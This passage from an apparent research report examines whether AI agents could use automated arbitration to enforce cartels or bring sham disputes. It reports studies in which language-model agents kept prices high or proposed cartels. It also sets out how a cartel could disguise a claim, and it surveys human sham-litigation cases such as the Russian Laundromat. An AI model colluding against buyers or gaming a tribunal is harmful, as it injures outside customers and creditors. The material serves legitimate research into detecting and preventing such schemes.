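Critics can object that results like these depend on artificial markets. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* presents the objection that laboratory games leave out uncertain demand, differing costs, regulators and concern for reputation. Collusion may be especially hard to sustain among many firms or when conditions change quickly. Agents that repeatedly maximise profit in a small, closed market may be exploiting the game's structure, and might not collude against unfamiliar competitors.

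The paper replies that simple markets probably understate the danger. Real markets often have stable competitors, predictable seasons and persistent demand, which are known to help people collude. It also argues that the objection would rule out any simulation. Researchers can't measure excess profits in real markets instead, because they don't know the true demand.

The reply shows that simplicity could bias the results in either direction, but not which bias is larger. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, agents in the same market either kept prices high or competed, depending on how the researchers had connected them to it, so a real company's system could do either. High prices also broke down against a well-informed rival. One conventional program used the language-model agent's prices to stay slightly below them and took 71% of the profits. After about 200 rounds, the agent gave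 up its high price.

Agents in the vending simulations proposed cartels, though they also broke them. These simulations are more detailed than the pricing games, so collusion is harder to dismiss as a product of very simple games. But they don't show how often agents would collude in actual business, where customers can leave and a company may review its agent's emails.

### Courts that researchers have simulated

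Researchers have built simulated courts, mainly to predict judgments or improve legal reasoning. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which agents debate as opposing lawyers or deliberate as judges. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) varies the disputants' strategies, the cause of the dispute and the mediator's expertise. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) uses language models to judge disputed bets on Polymarket, a prediction market, and finds that the models' decisions closely match the final outcomes. None of these projects sets out to measure whether the two sides cooperate against someone else.

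*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study. A company and three workers, all run by DeepSeek-Chat, spend four simulated months in an isolated town. The company's goal is to maximise profit, while the workers' goals concern pay, hours and safety. The agents can file lawsuits, and language models act as judges and legislators.

In one version, the researchers made the legal system corrupt. Any ruling or new law that favoured the workers had a 70% chance of being flipped to favour the company. The workers filed an average of 3.7 lawsuits per run, down from 7 in the honest system, while the company's average rose from 0.8 to 4.3. Each version had only six runs, but the pattern suggests that agents will use a tribunal more if it favours them. The researchers imposed the bias themselves, so the company never had to win over a judge. The company and the workers were also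 real opponents, so the experiment didn't test sham disputes.

In another version, which had no legal system, the company tried eight times across six runs to weaken strikes by offering bonuses to individual workers. In seven of those cases, fewer than two workers kept protesting. Such a deal resembles a settlement that benefits the people who sign it and leaves others worse off. The runs show that the agents can find one by themselves, but not that they would use a court to make it binding.

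### The missing experiment

The bakers' case would make a practical test, with one agent for each bakery and one for the mill. The contract terms and eight o'clock deliveries would stay the same. Researchers would prompt each agent to keep its principal's costs down, without mentioning collusion. The agents could file, contest and settle claims, and cite earlier rulings to an AI arbitrator.

In half the runs, a ruling would affect only the two parties. In the other half, later arbitrators would also apply it to the mill's contracts, with everything else unchanged. If the bakeries filed more claims against each other and contested fewer of them when rulings also applied to the mill's contracts, the likely reason would be that the rulings were useful against the mill.

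Further versions could each change one feature:

| Change | What it would test |
|---|---|
| The bakeries can message each other but can't file claims. | Whether a tribunal adds anything to ordinary communication |
| The bakeries choose and pay the arbitrator. | Whether they pick arbitrators who rule against the mill |
| The mill receives notice and can argue. | Whether hearing from an outsider prevents the scheme |
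| One bakery really does owe the other money. | How often observers mistake an honest case for a sham |
| One agent earns a reward for high ratings from its opponent. | Whether it settles its principal's claim too cheaply |
| The prompts tell the bakeries to work together against the mill. | How much worse the harm is when the principals want it |

The messaging version would deal with the problem in *Colosseum*, where a private channel also let the agents communicate more. The researchers should measure the mill's losses directly, because a score based on the same warning signs as the detector would repeat the weakness of the enforcer study. They should also count how often an agent conceded a claim that it had evidence against.

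The copying method from *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* would help explain any cooperation. The researchers could copy a run just before one bakery conceded a claim, force it to contest the claim in the copy, and see whether the other bakery retaliated. With 90 runs of each version, they would have about a 90% chance of detecting a rise in sham claims from 10% of runs to 30%. If the bakeries did not file more claims when rulings applied to the mill than when they did not, that would be evidence that the models tested don't bring sham disputes without being told to, though companies could still instruct their agents to bring them.

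## How can a tribunal hold a cartel together?

The members of a cartel agree to keep prices high, but each could make more money by breaking the agreement. A firm that secretly cuts its price while the others hold theirs wins customers from all of them. The others may not notice for months, since weak demand could also explain a fall in their sales. They usually can't sue to enforce the agreement either, because price fixing is illegal in most countries. In 1964 the economist George Stigler argued that secret price cuts were the main threat to any attempt to collude.

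Many cartels have lasted longer than this argument suggests. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, found an average life of about five years across a range of studies, though many cartels collapsed within a year and some lasted for decades. Cheating ended them only occasionally. More often, new competitors entered the market or the members couldn't agree on how to adjust the deal when conditions changed. The studies' samples are not random, and some contain only cartels that prosecutors caught. The successful cartels still guarded against cheating. They set up joint sales agencies, or reported regularly to each other or to a third party, because watching one another was cheaper than fighting price wars.

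A tribunal could help hold a cartel together. How much it would help depends on how quickly members would otherwise detect cheating and how much they care about future profits.

### How much patience a cartel needs

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and each chooses how much to sell. The price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. Together they would earn the most by selling 50 units, or 25 each. But if one firm keeps to 25, the other earns the most by selling 37.5.

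| | Firm A sells | Firm B sells | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the cartel | 25 | 25 | $50.00 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| A cheats | 37.5 | 25 | $37.50 | $1,406 | $938 |
| Both compete | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | $33.33 | $1,111 | $1,111 |

If the firms met only once, they would compete. If they meet every period, B can threaten to compete forever once it catches A cheating. Let *d* be the weight that A places on the next period, so that at *d* = 0.9, a profit of $100 next period is worth $90 now. Cheating gains A $156 immediately and costs it $139 in every later period. Those losses are worth 139 × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …), which adds up to 139 × *d*/(1 − *d*). A keeps its promise if the losses are at least as large as the gain. Rearranged, the condition is:

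*d* ≥ (cheating profit − cartel profit) / (cheating profit − competitive profit)

Here that is 156/295, so *d* must be at least 0.53. An MIT OpenCourseWare problem set on the same kind of market gives the exact value, 9/17. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter on cartels that hold without courts, shows that the threshold rises with the number of firms. With ten firms in this market, it would be 0.75.

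Slow detection also raises the threshold. If B needs two periods to discover the cheating, A collects the extra $156 twice before it loses anything. The condition then applies to *d*² instead of *d*, so *d* must be at least 0.73. A tribunal that exposed cheating one period sooner would therefore allow less patient firms to collude.

A fine can remove the need for patience. Both firms could put money in escrow before each period, and an arbitrator could take it from a firm that sells more than 25 units. As in the enforcer experiment, the expected fine has to exceed the gain from breaking the rule, which is $156 here. If it does, and the firm loses the money in the same period, cheating is unprofitable whatever *d* is. Both firms would willingly post the money, because if A didn't, B would expect it to cheat and would compete at once, leaving A with $1,111 instead of $1,250.

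A human cartel has trouble finding someone who will hold its money without stealing it or reporting the scheme. Automated escrow would remove the risk of theft, but the cartel would still need an arbitrator willing to enforce its members' promises to each other.

### A judge with no police

The best-known model of a private tribunal concerns honest trade. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) tries to explain how medieval merchants could trust strangers at the Champagne fairs, which drew traders from across Europe to northern France in the 12th and 13th centuries. A merchant could sell poor goods and leave town before anyone noticed. Judges had little power over merchants from distant places, so it is not obvious why anyone would have obeyed them.

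The model treats each trade as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if both were honest. If merchants knew how everyone had behaved, they could punish a cheat without a judge, even if the cheat never met the same partner twice. If they know nothing about each other's past, everyone cheats. The judge keeps the missing records, and each trade follows five steps:

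1. Each merchant can pay the judge to check whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. They trade, and each either keeps its promise or cheats.
3. A merchant who was cheated can pay to bring a claim, but only if it checked its partner's record first.
4. The judge establishes the truth and awards damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and the judge records any refusal.

Merchants refuse to trade with anyone who has an unpaid judgment. This boycott is the only sanction, so the damages have to fall within limits. They must cost the cheat at least as much as it gained, and they must give the victim enough to make a claim worthwhile. But they can't cost the cheat more than its future trade is worth, or it would refuse to pay and leave. Let an honest trade earn each side 1, let cheating an honest partner earn *a*, and let a check cost *Q*. The cost of paying, *P*, must then satisfy:

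*a* − 1 ≤ *P* ≤ (1 − *Q*) × *d*/(1 − *d*)

The system can work even when the temptation to cheat is strong. In one of the paper's examples, cheating pays seven times as much as honesty, a check costs a third of the profit from an honest trade, and half the value of any payment is lost in the transfer. Merchants still behave honestly if *d* is at least 0.9.

Checking a partner's record protects every merchant, because it deters cheating in general, but each merchant would prefer that others paid for the checks. The third step solves this problem. The judge hears claims only from merchants who made a check, which gives each merchant a private reason to pay for one.

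The history behind the model is disputed. Edwards and Ogilvie find in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. If they are right, the fairs are a poor example of private judges working without a state, though the model's logic doesn't depend on the fairs.

### Replacing honest delivery with a price floor

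The model's conditions depend only on what the two parties earn, so they also apply to a promise that harms someone else. In the market above, suppose each seller promises to sell no more than 25 units, but one cheats and sells the competitive 33⅓. The cheat earns $1,389 and its loyal rival $1,042. On a scale where competitive profit is 0 and each seller's extra $139 from the cartel is 1, cheating a loyal rival earns 2 and being cheated earns −0.5. Milgrom and colleagues assume payoffs of this kind.

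In their table of examples, the system works for a temptation of 2 at *d* = 0.67, even if a check costs half the gain from cooperating and half of any payment is lost. A limit on output that keeps the price at $50 is therefore as enforceable as a promise to deliver good cloth.

Two firms that face each other every period could collude without this judge, since they need a *d* of only 0.53. The judge becomes useful if rivals keep changing. For example, AI agents might bid for cleaning contracts in hundreds of towns and meet a different competitor each time. If an agent broke the price floor in one town, its rival in the next would be unaware of it. With a shared register of unpaid judgments, every later rival would know to compete with that agent instead of cooperating.

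The main difference is that a cartel's buyers, who are outside the agreement, bear the cost. In the market above, moving from competition to the cartel raises the firms' joint profit by $278 a period and costs buyers $972, counting both the higher price and the purchases they give up. The model has no buyers outside the trade, so it doesn't include that loss.

This overlap creates a problem for competition law. The law has traditionally treated a joint refusal to deal as automatically illegal, but merchants often need one to punish wrongdoing that courts can't reach, as Richman (2009) notes in *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms*. Richman concludes that if the law aims at economic efficiency, it should drop any heightened presumption against reputation systems that use such boycotts. That is reasonable when a register lists merchants who failed to deliver. But a cartel could run an identical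 register, so a regulator would have to examine the promises that the judgments enforce.

### Judges who extort

In this model, a judge can ruin an honest merchant by falsely reporting an unpaid judgment. Milgrom and colleagues therefore consider a judge who threatens to do this unless the merchant pays a bribe.

They find that the threat can fail even if the victim cannot tell anyone about it. Suppose every merchant expects that a judge who has collected one bribe will demand another before each trade, taking all the profit. Paying the first bribe then gains the merchant very little, because its best plan afterwards would be to cheat its current partner, ignore the judgment and give up on future trade. A merchant who values future trade enough refuses the bribe, skips one trade and returns next time. The judge gets no bribe and loses a fee, so it has no reason to make the threat.

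This requires more patience than the basic system. With the cartel's payoffs and a check that costs half the gain from cooperating, *d* would have to be at least 0.75 instead of 0.67. A cartel with *d* between those values could support an honest judge but would be vulnerable to a corrupt one.

Milgrom and colleagues leave a harder case unsolved, in which a merchant bribes the judge to hide an unpaid judgment. A seller that had undercut a cartel's price floor could do the same, so cartels would need honest judges as much as honest merchants do. Stone's draft protocol selects arbitrators at random and keeps a permanent index of rulings, which would make such bribes more difficult in both cases.

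### Tribunals that competitors ran

American film distributors organised a boycott similar to the one in the model in the 1920s. Ten of them supplied about 60% of the films shown in some 25,000 theatres, and no distributor had enough films to fill an average theatre's programme. The ten agreed to deal only on a standard contract that sent disputes to arbitration. Each arbitration board had three local managers from the distributors and three theatre owners or managers. The boards' rules were on file with the American Arbitration Association, which now offers the AI Arbitrator.

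If a theatre refused to arbitrate or ignored an award, every distributor it had a contract with had to demand a security deposit. If the theatre didn't pay within seven days, they had to stop supplying films, and after ten more days they could cancel their contracts. No distributor could resume supply until the theatre posted the deposit or obeyed the award. This last rule also restrained the distributors, because none of them could win business by supplying a theatre that the others had cut off.

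In *Paramount Famous Lasky Corporation et al. v. United States* (1930), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this arrangement unreasonably restrained trade. The distributors had argued that arbitration suited their industry because a film could lose its value while a lawsuit dragged on. The Court accepted that this might be true, but held that companies could not suppress competition "under the guise of arbitration". The government also argued that the boards were unfair, citing records in which distributors had filed more than 94% of the claims and won almost all of them, but the Court's decision did not depend on those figures.

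The industry had already dropped the scheme the previous October, according to a statement by the film executive Will Hays reported in Motion Picture News (1930). The Court did not find that the distributors had fixed film prices. They had used the tribunals to impose common terms on their customers, which is a weaker form of cooperation than a price floor.

Dressmakers went further and used tribunals against their own members. In 1936, the 176 manufacturers in the Fashion Originators' Guild sold more than 60% of the women's garments in the United States that wholesaled for $10.75 or more. They wanted to stop shops from selling cheaper copies of their designs, which neither patents nor copyright protected. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), the Guild sent "shoppers" to look for copies, and a system of trial and appeal tribunals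 decided whether a dress was a copy. The Guild listed shops that wouldn't cooperate on red cards, and members could not sell to them. About 12,000 retailers signed up, more than half of them only because of the threatened boycott.

The Guild audited its members' books to find out who was still selling to red-carded shops. It fined one violator $1,500 and warned that the next offence would cost $5,000. In the condition for cooperation, the audits raised the chance of detection and the fines took away the profit from cheating. The Court condemned the scheme, partly because the Guild had set up its own tribunals to judge and punish violations. The tribunals may have judged accurately which dresses were copies, but that would have made the boycott more effective. Fair hearings would therefore not have protected shoppers who wanted a cheaper dress.

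### The sugar refiners' weekly hearings

The most detailed record of competitors judging one another comes from the Sugar Institute, formed in 1927 by fourteen firms with nearly all US cane sugar refining capacity. Louis Placé, a vice president at one of the refiners, wrote more than 500 pages of candid notes on its meetings. *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) uses the notes to explain how the cartel held together.

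The Institute standardised the terms of sale so that secret discounts would be easier to see, but it did not fix prices or output. A refiner could hide a price cut by offering longer credit, charging less for storage, or selling good sugar as damaged. The Institute regulated all of these practices, and the refiners gave up some savings as a result. For example, large buyers in Buffalo were willing to pay the higher rail rate for delivery by barge, but the Institute refused because barge deliveries could conceal discounts.

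The weekly meetings worked partly as a court. In March 1929, one refiner accused another, Federal, of cutting its price by loading barges for free. They argued over whether "free on board" included the cost of loading. In another case, an Institute investigator produced an invoice as proof that the refiner Godchaux had sold sugar to a forbidden broker. Placé examined the invoice and concluded that it only reflected Godchaux's bookkeeping, and the other refiners learned of the mistake. Members also cited earlier decisions as precedents.

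Such hearings have little role in standard theories of collusion. In an influential model by Green and Porter, firms can't tell cheating from weak demand, so they start a price war whenever the price falls far enough, even if nobody has cheated. The refiners, by contrast, could investigate before they retaliated, and one that retaliated without the Institute's approval risked being treated as a cheat itself. When the refiners found a violation, they usually let it pass once it stopped, or responded in kind. If one refiner gave customers extra time to take delivery, for example, others did the same.

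The cartel had considerable success. The refiners' markup, as a share of the price, more than doubled after the Institute began. The increase can't all be attributed to the hearings, because the Institute introduced its common terms and inspections at the same time. Its discipline was also weak in the South, where an investigator described its code as ineffective in Texas. The hearings couldn't bind firms outside the Institute, and imports of refined sugar rose from less than half a percent of American consumption to almost 15% in 1933. The Supreme Court outlawed most of the Institute's practices in 1936.

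### Would agents that can see every price need a judge?

One objection is that AI agents don't need a tribunal because they can watch each other's prices and respond in seconds. There is some support for this. Milgrom and colleagues conclude that institutions are often unnecessary when everyone has complete information, and simulated sellers have kept prices high just by seeing what their rivals charged.

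The arithmetic also supports the objection. If a firm values a profit one year away at 90% of the same profit today, its *d* for a single day is about 0.9997. In the two-firm example, cheating could go unpunished for about six years and still be unprofitable, if permanent punishment was certain to follow. Firms can also use harsher punishments. The MIT chapter describes a strategy in which everyone floods the market for one period after any cheating, driving the price to zero, and then returns to the cartel. A cheating firm would gain $156 now and lose $1,250 next period, so a *d* of 0.125 would be enough to deter it.

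These calculations assume that the agents know when someone has cheated. The sugar refiners could already see every posted price, and they matched public cuts within minutes. They set up the Institute because they couldn't see discounts hidden in terms other than price. Business contracts that AI agents negotiate privately would allow discounts to be hidden in the same way. A public price feed wouldn't reveal these discounts, but a dispute over the contract might.

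A price war is also an expensive way to correct a mistake. Flooding the market costs the loyal firm its whole profit for the period, while fining the other firm costs it nothing. Barry, Hatfield and colleagues argue that firms have much more scope to collude than standard models imply if they can punish each other without using price. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), a later study by Levenstein and Suslow, finds that international cartels were less likely to break up if they had a compensation scheme for changes in demand, and more likely to if they retaliated against suspected cheats. Retaliation may be a symptom of a failing cartel as well as a cause, but the pattern suggests that a tribunal able to order compensation would be useful even to firms that could start a price war.

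Agents may also lack patience. If a developer rewards an agent for this week's profit, the agent may act as though *d* were close to zero, however patient its principal is. Only an immediate penalty would then deter it from cheating the cartel. The objection is therefore strongest for a few patient sellers with public prices and simple products. A tribunal would help a cartel most where terms are private, rivals keep changing or agents have short horizons.

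### How a cartel could disguise its claim

A firm could hardly ask an arbitrator to punish a rival for breaking an illegal agreement, but it could seek the same penalty for breach of an ordinary-looking contract. Suppose two mills have secretly agreed on a floor price for flour. Each orders a few sacks a week from the other, with $200 in escrow and a guarantee that no other customer pays less. A mill that undercuts the floor breaks the guarantee, and an arbitrator who knows nothing about the floor could order a full refund. If undercutting gains a mill $156, as in the example, the refund would deter it if the other mill could prove the breach about 80% of the time.

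Under Stone's rules, the penalty would come within hours of a claim, but the injured mill would have only three days to find evidence of a private sale to someone else. The example shows only that the draft's rules would allow such a scheme.

Filing would also create evidence that the mills could not destroy, such as a ruling in Stone's index. Placé, by contrast, testified at the trial that he had regularly destroyed his notes once he received the Sugar Institute's official minutes, which revealed much less.

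## How have sham lawsuits been used against outsiders?

In a sham dispute, the parties don't actually disagree. They go to court because a judge's order can do something their own agreement can't, such as overturning a law or giving a false debt priority over real ones. By contrast, the members of a cartel that disguises its claims have a real dispute, because one of them has broken the deal.

### A tenant who never met his lawyer

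During the Second World War, the US government limited rents in some areas under the Emergency Price Control Act of 1942. A tenant in northern Indiana sued his landlord, Johnson, for charging more than the limit and asked for triple damages. Johnson argued that the Act was unconstitutional because Congress had delegated too much of its power to the official who set the limits. The district court agreed and dismissed the claim.

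In *United States v. Johnson* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court described a tenant who had sued his landlord under a false name at the landlord's request. The tenant hadn't hired, paid or met his own lawyer, and hadn't read the complaint. He learned from a local newspaper how much money he was demanding. The landlord denied none of this, and admitted that his own lawyer had agreed to find the tenant a lawyer. Nobody filed a brief on the tenant's behalf.

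This client had agreed to the arrangement, unlike clients whose lawyers betray them. Other tenants stood to lose, because the Act kept their rents down.

The scheme failed because the government joined the case to defend the Act. It obtained a sworn statement from the tenant and asked the district court to dismiss the suit as collusive. The court refused, so the government appealed. The tenant also had permission to appeal, but never took the steps needed to bring his appeal before the Supreme Court. If the government had stayed out, the ruling against the Act would probably have stood.

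The Supreme Court called the suit collusive because it was "not in any real sense adversary", although the government did not allege that the parties had given the court false facts. The tenant had not taken part in the case, controlled it or paid for it. The Court reasoned that a judge cannot safely decide a case without a real dispute, especially when the question is whether a law is constitutional. It added that even a judgment about purely private rights cannot stand if one party controlled the suit by paying both sides' fees. The Court threw out the ruling without deciding whether the Act was valid.

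The district judge had heard both sides, because the government had filed a brief supporting the Act, but the ruling was still thrown out. Real opposition therefore does more than supply the judge with arguments. By choosing his opponent, the landlord had also chosen the facts, the timing and the court in which the Act would be tested. If a dispute system accepted comments from outsiders but never checked who controlled the two parties, colluders could still make those choices.

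### The Russian Laundromat

The largest known scheme of this kind used Moldovan courts to move money out of Russia between 2010 and 2014. *The Russian Laundromat Exposed* (2017), an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, traced $20.8 billion through a core of 21 companies in Britain, Cyprus and New Zealand whose real owners were hidden. Some of the money may have come from rigged state contracts or tax evasion, so the outsiders who lost probably included the Russian public.

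The German Marshall Fund's *Massive Russian Financial Flows Through Moldova Show Small Jurisdictions Matter* reports that Moldindconbank, the Moldovan bank that received the money, could not legally refuse a transfer that a court had ordered. This is why the organisers wanted court orders. Without one, the bank might have questioned a suspicious transfer between two companies.

An order issued in the town of Căușeni in March 2011 shows how the scheme worked. Moldova's highest court, the Curtea Supremă de Justiție, set out the details in *Decizie cu privire la recurs* (2025).

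1. **A debt.** A Birmingham company, Augela Systems, appeared to have issued a promissory note, which is a signed promise to pay. A London company, Valemont Properties, claimed to hold the note and to be owed $200 million. Two Moscow firms had supposedly guaranteed the debt.
2. **A local guarantor.** A Moldovan man appeared as another guarantor, which gave a Moldovan court a pretext to hear the case. He later testified that someone he barely knew had paid him $100 to sign several blank sheets and write out a receipt from dictation. He had never heard of Valemont or Augela.
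3. **A claim.** The court registered Valemont's claim on 14 March. The fee was 25,000 lei, or roughly $2,000.
4. **An order.** A judge signed the order on 18 March without a hearing. Moldova's procedure for payment orders lets a judge decide on the claimant's documents alone, and the debtor can object afterwards.
5. **Consent.** Letters from all the debtors entered the file on the same day, stating that they had no objection. One of them gave the wrong date for the order.
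6. **Payment.** A bailiff opened enforcement that day too. The money came out of accounts that Russian banks held at Moldindconbank, and went on to Valemont's accounts there and at Trasta Komercbanka in Latvia.

Other cases followed the same pattern. Mosneag (2026), in *Rusia*, reports that the Moldovan guarantors were often homeless or ordinary people who didn't know their names were on the papers. According to the German Marshall Fund, Moldova's parliament had recently capped court fees for debt claims, which made the scheme cheaper to run. Stone's draft protocol also caps its filing fee, at $1,000 regardless of the size of the claim.

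Nearly $13 billion of the money passed through the Latvian bank. Latvia is in the European Union, so other banks were less likely to question payments from there. OCCRP counted 26,746 payments from the core companies to recipients in 96 countries.

The judge in Căușeni had several reasons to refuse the order. He had only uncertified photocopies, and some of the documents were in untranslated English. His copy of the note didn't show that Valemont owned it. Three of the four debtors were abroad, which was itself a ground for refusal under Moldovan law. A corrected copy of the note appeared in the file after he had signed the order, and nobody could explain how it got there.

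A review by Curtea Supremă de Justiție found 53 applications for large payments involving foreign companies. Judges granted 29 and rejected 24, so the defects were evidently visible to a judge who looked for them. But a refusal in one court did not stop another court from issuing an order, and the organisers needed only enough willing judges to keep the money moving.

### How the judges' cases ended

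By March 2017, prosecutors had charged 16 judges, according to OCCRP. Some courts have since acquitted judges and others have convicted them. The convictions described here brought no punishment because the time limit for prosecution had run out.

In August 2025, the supreme court gave its first judgment in this group of cases, on the Căușeni order, according to Moldpres' *Supreme Court of Justice delivered first verdict in Russian Laundromat cases*. The judges voted four to one that their former colleague had knowingly issued an unlawful order and played a key role in a plan to obtain it by fraud. The five-year limit for prosecution had expired in March 2016, six months before the criminal investigation began. Prosecutors had at first charged him with a more serious version of the offence, involving grave consequences, but dropped that element in 2021.

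Other cases ended the same way. A former vice president of the court in Comrat was found guilty over orders that prosecutors linked to about $1.2 billion, according to IPN's *Former Vice President of Comrat Court found guilty in Laundromat case*. In December 2025, an appeal court upheld the conviction of a judge who had ordered payments of $180 million and $610 million, according to Moldpres' *Another former magistrate of Moldova found guilty in 'Laundromat' scheme avoids punishment*.

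Some judges have sought money from the state. Prosecutors cleared one former judge of money laundering in 2020, and a court convicted him in 2021 of issuing an unlawful order, according to Mija's *Laundromat case* (2025). He later won 400,000 lei in compensation for the laundering case, but the award is under challenge. Five judges got their jobs back, with pay for the time they were suspended, after prosecutors dropped charges against them, according to Moldpres' *Superior Council of Magistracy accepts reinstatement of five judges*.

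The Căușeni judge's defence is relevant to systems that treat silence as consent. He argued that his order had become final because nobody had objected, so no criminal court could call it unlawful. The supreme court replied that a ruling becomes final in this sense only after a judge has heard both sides. A payment order can't be appealed and can be cancelled only if a debtor objects. In this case, letters in all the debtors' names accepted the order within hours of its signing, so nobody was going to object. Any objection would also have gone back to the judge who signed the order. If the court had accepted his argument, the parties' collusion would have protected him from prosecution.

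### Invented debts in China

China made false litigation a separate crime in 2015. Article 307-1 of its Criminal Law covers anyone who brings a civil case based on fabricated facts and thereby disrupts the courts or seriously harms someone else's rights. The penalty is up to three years in prison, or up to seven in serious cases.

The country's highest court and its top prosecutors' office listed the usual forms of sham lawsuit in a 2018 interpretation. A husband may invent a debt with a friend's help so that his wife has to share it. A company's director may work with someone outside the company to invent a debt that the company has to pay. A debtor whose property is about to be sold may invent a creditor with a prior right to the proceeds. In each case, the absent party is easy to identify, unlike the Russian taxpayers in the Laundromat case, and often has a strong reason to complain.

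In a case that the Supreme People's Court decided in 2015, a Shanghai biotechnology company had sued a property developer in Liaoning province for 86.5 million yuan in unpaid loans, and the developer did not dispute the debt. After another of the developer's creditors objected, the court found that the same people controlled both companies and that the developer had transferred the loan money back out. It rejected the claim and fined each company 500,000 yuan.

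The Chinese courts also have a list of warning signs, which the Supreme People's Court issued in 2016:

- The parties are relatives, friends or linked companies.
- The claim is far larger than the claimant could plausibly have lent.
- The story behind the claim defies common sense.
- The parties don't disagree about anything of substance.
- The evidence is thin, but the parties quickly reach a settlement and ask the court to confirm it.

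The Căușeni claim showed several of these. The trial court thought that even a layperson would doubt that a resident of a small town owed a British company $200 million. *United States v. Johnson* would be harder to catch with the list, and might not count as false litigation under Chinese law, because nobody had fabricated the facts. The bakers' claim is similar, because the sacks really did arrive at eight and the arbitrator would be interpreting a real contract. A rule requiring real opponents would therefore cover cases that a rule against fabricated evidence misses.

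Sham arbitration can harm creditors in the same way. China's top prosecutors' office published an example from Fujian province in 2019. A man had lent 339,500 yuan to the former head of a tea company personally. When a court auctioned the company's factory and land, the lender wanted to be repaid from the proceeds before the company's creditors. The borrower's son, who now headed the company, agreed to help. Because workers' wages take priority over ordinary debts, they drew up false papers showing that the company owed 414,700 yuan in wages to 13 people, including the lender's wife and daughter.

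They took the claim to a local labour arbitration commission, a public body that handles employment disputes. The arbitrator knew that the 13 people were not employees but confirmed the debt anyway. They then asked a court to enforce it. Neither side had any reason to challenge the arbitrator. The other creditors did, but they were not parties to the arbitration.

### Where automated systems have the same openings

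These cases have several conditions in common, and the drafts for AI agents reproduce most of them.

| Condition | In the human cases | In the drafts for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody contests the claim. | The Indiana tenant's lawyer filed no brief. The Moldovan debtors sent letters of consent. | Kotecha's protocol allows a ruling by default. Stone's has no rule for an unanswered claim. |
| The decision is quick and rests on documents. | The Căușeni judge took four days and held no hearing. | Stone gives an AI panel four hours and allows up to 20 files. |
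| The order affects someone absent. | Tenants, a bank or other creditors bore the effects. | A ruling can influence later cases on the same contract template. |
| The parties have a hidden link. | One person paid for both sides, or the same people controlled them. | Neither draft requires the two principals to be independent. |

A hidden link between the parties is stronger evidence of a sham than an uncontested claim or a fast procedure, since honest parties also leave claims uncontested and choose fast procedures. Speed wasn't essential in *United States v. Johnson*, where the parties wanted a precedent rather than a payment. The hidden link distinguishes a sham from an honest case with the same paperwork, but a tribunal that reads only what the parties submit is unlikely to find it.

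An AI agent's silence would be harder to interpret than a person's, because the agent might have crashed, missed the notice, or followed an instruction not to spend money on small claims. Silence would also leave less evidence than written consent. The Moldovan debtors wrote letters of consent that weren't required, and the letters helped expose them because companies in Moscow and Birmingham had approved an order within hours of its signing. Under a default rule, the second party can get the same result by doing nothing, leaving no letter for an investigator to question.

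In Stone's draft, a seller's silence about a claim is more dangerous than a buyer's silence about a delivery. The buyer's silence mostly affects that buyer, but after the seller's silence the panel may issue a ruling that others can cite. The Moldovan court's distinction would help here by letting an uncontested ruling settle what the parties owe each other without having any force in later cases.

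### Would better records have stopped the Laundromat?

A defender of automated systems could argue that the Laundromat depended on poor records. In the 41-sheet Căușeni file, the receipt for the court fee was dated three days after the claim, and several documents had bypassed the court's registry. Software could have rejected the claim because the fee was unpaid or because the note didn't name Valemont. A tamper-evident log would have shown when each document arrived. These measures would have made this particular order harder to obtain.

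Good records would not have exposed the central lie, though. The guarantor had signed the blank sheets, so a check would have found his signature genuine, and the companies did consent to the order. The organisers could have met stricter checks with a complete file, because they controlled the supposed lender and borrower and could make them agree on any story. In *United States v. Johnson*, the papers contained no known falsehoods to detect.

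The Moldovan courts were partly automated. An electronic system registered the claim and randomly assigned it to the judge, recording the time to the second. The judge cited the random assignment in his defence. A random draw like the one in Stone's draft offers less protection if parties can keep filing until they get a friendly judge, or if many judges would approve an uncontested claim without looking closely.

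The judge also told investigators that his clerk had prepared the order and that he had only signed it. The supreme court did not accept this as an innocent explanation. A person who signs awards drafted by software could also approve them without checking, because an uncontested case gives that person little reason to look beyond the draft.

Records are most useful when someone compares many cases, because a single $200 million claim might be an oddity but dozens with the same structure would be hard to explain. A searchable index like Stone's could reveal that pattern in minutes. Moldova already had some of the necessary information. According to the German Marshall Fund, Moldindconbank reported suspicious transactions to the authorities but kept serving the customers. The fund also notes that most of the payments were in dollars and so passed through New York, where the US government could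 have seen them if it had kept a database of international payments. A better index would help only if someone were assigned to search it and had the power to stop a payment before it left escrow.

Automation could also remove a safeguard that partly worked in Moldova, where 24 applications failed because different judges reached different decisions. If every claim went to copies of one AI model and one copy accepted a sham file, the others would probably accept it too. The same consistency would help if the model was good at spotting shams.

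### How common are sham disputes?

These cases cannot show how often people bring sham disputes. Investigators learned of them because an outsider had a reason and a way to object, or because journalists obtained bank records. A sham that costs thousands of people a few dollars each is much less likely to draw an objection. Officials also detect more cases when they look harder, so an increase in detected cases may reflect better enforcement rather than more fraud.

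Even the size of the Laundromat is uncertain. The German Marshall Fund calculated that about $80 billion entered Moldova from Russia and other former Soviet states between 2010 and 2014, of which ordinary trade and remittances would explain only about $10 billion. The remaining $70 billion is far more than the $20 billion that investigators have traced, but the calculation doesn't establish how much of it was illicit or how much moved by court order.

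The usefulness of a warning sign depends on how common shams are, which is uncertain. In an invented example, a dispute service receives 100,000 uncontested claims, and a warning sign appears in 90% of shams and 5% of honest claims. If one claim in 1,000 is a sham, the service will flag 90 shams and about 5,000 honest claims, so fewer than 2% of the flagged claims will be shams. If one in 50 is a sham, the figure rises to 27%. A service that doesn't know how common shams are can't tell whether a flag justifies freezing a payment or only a closer look.

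## When do representatives settle against the people they represent?

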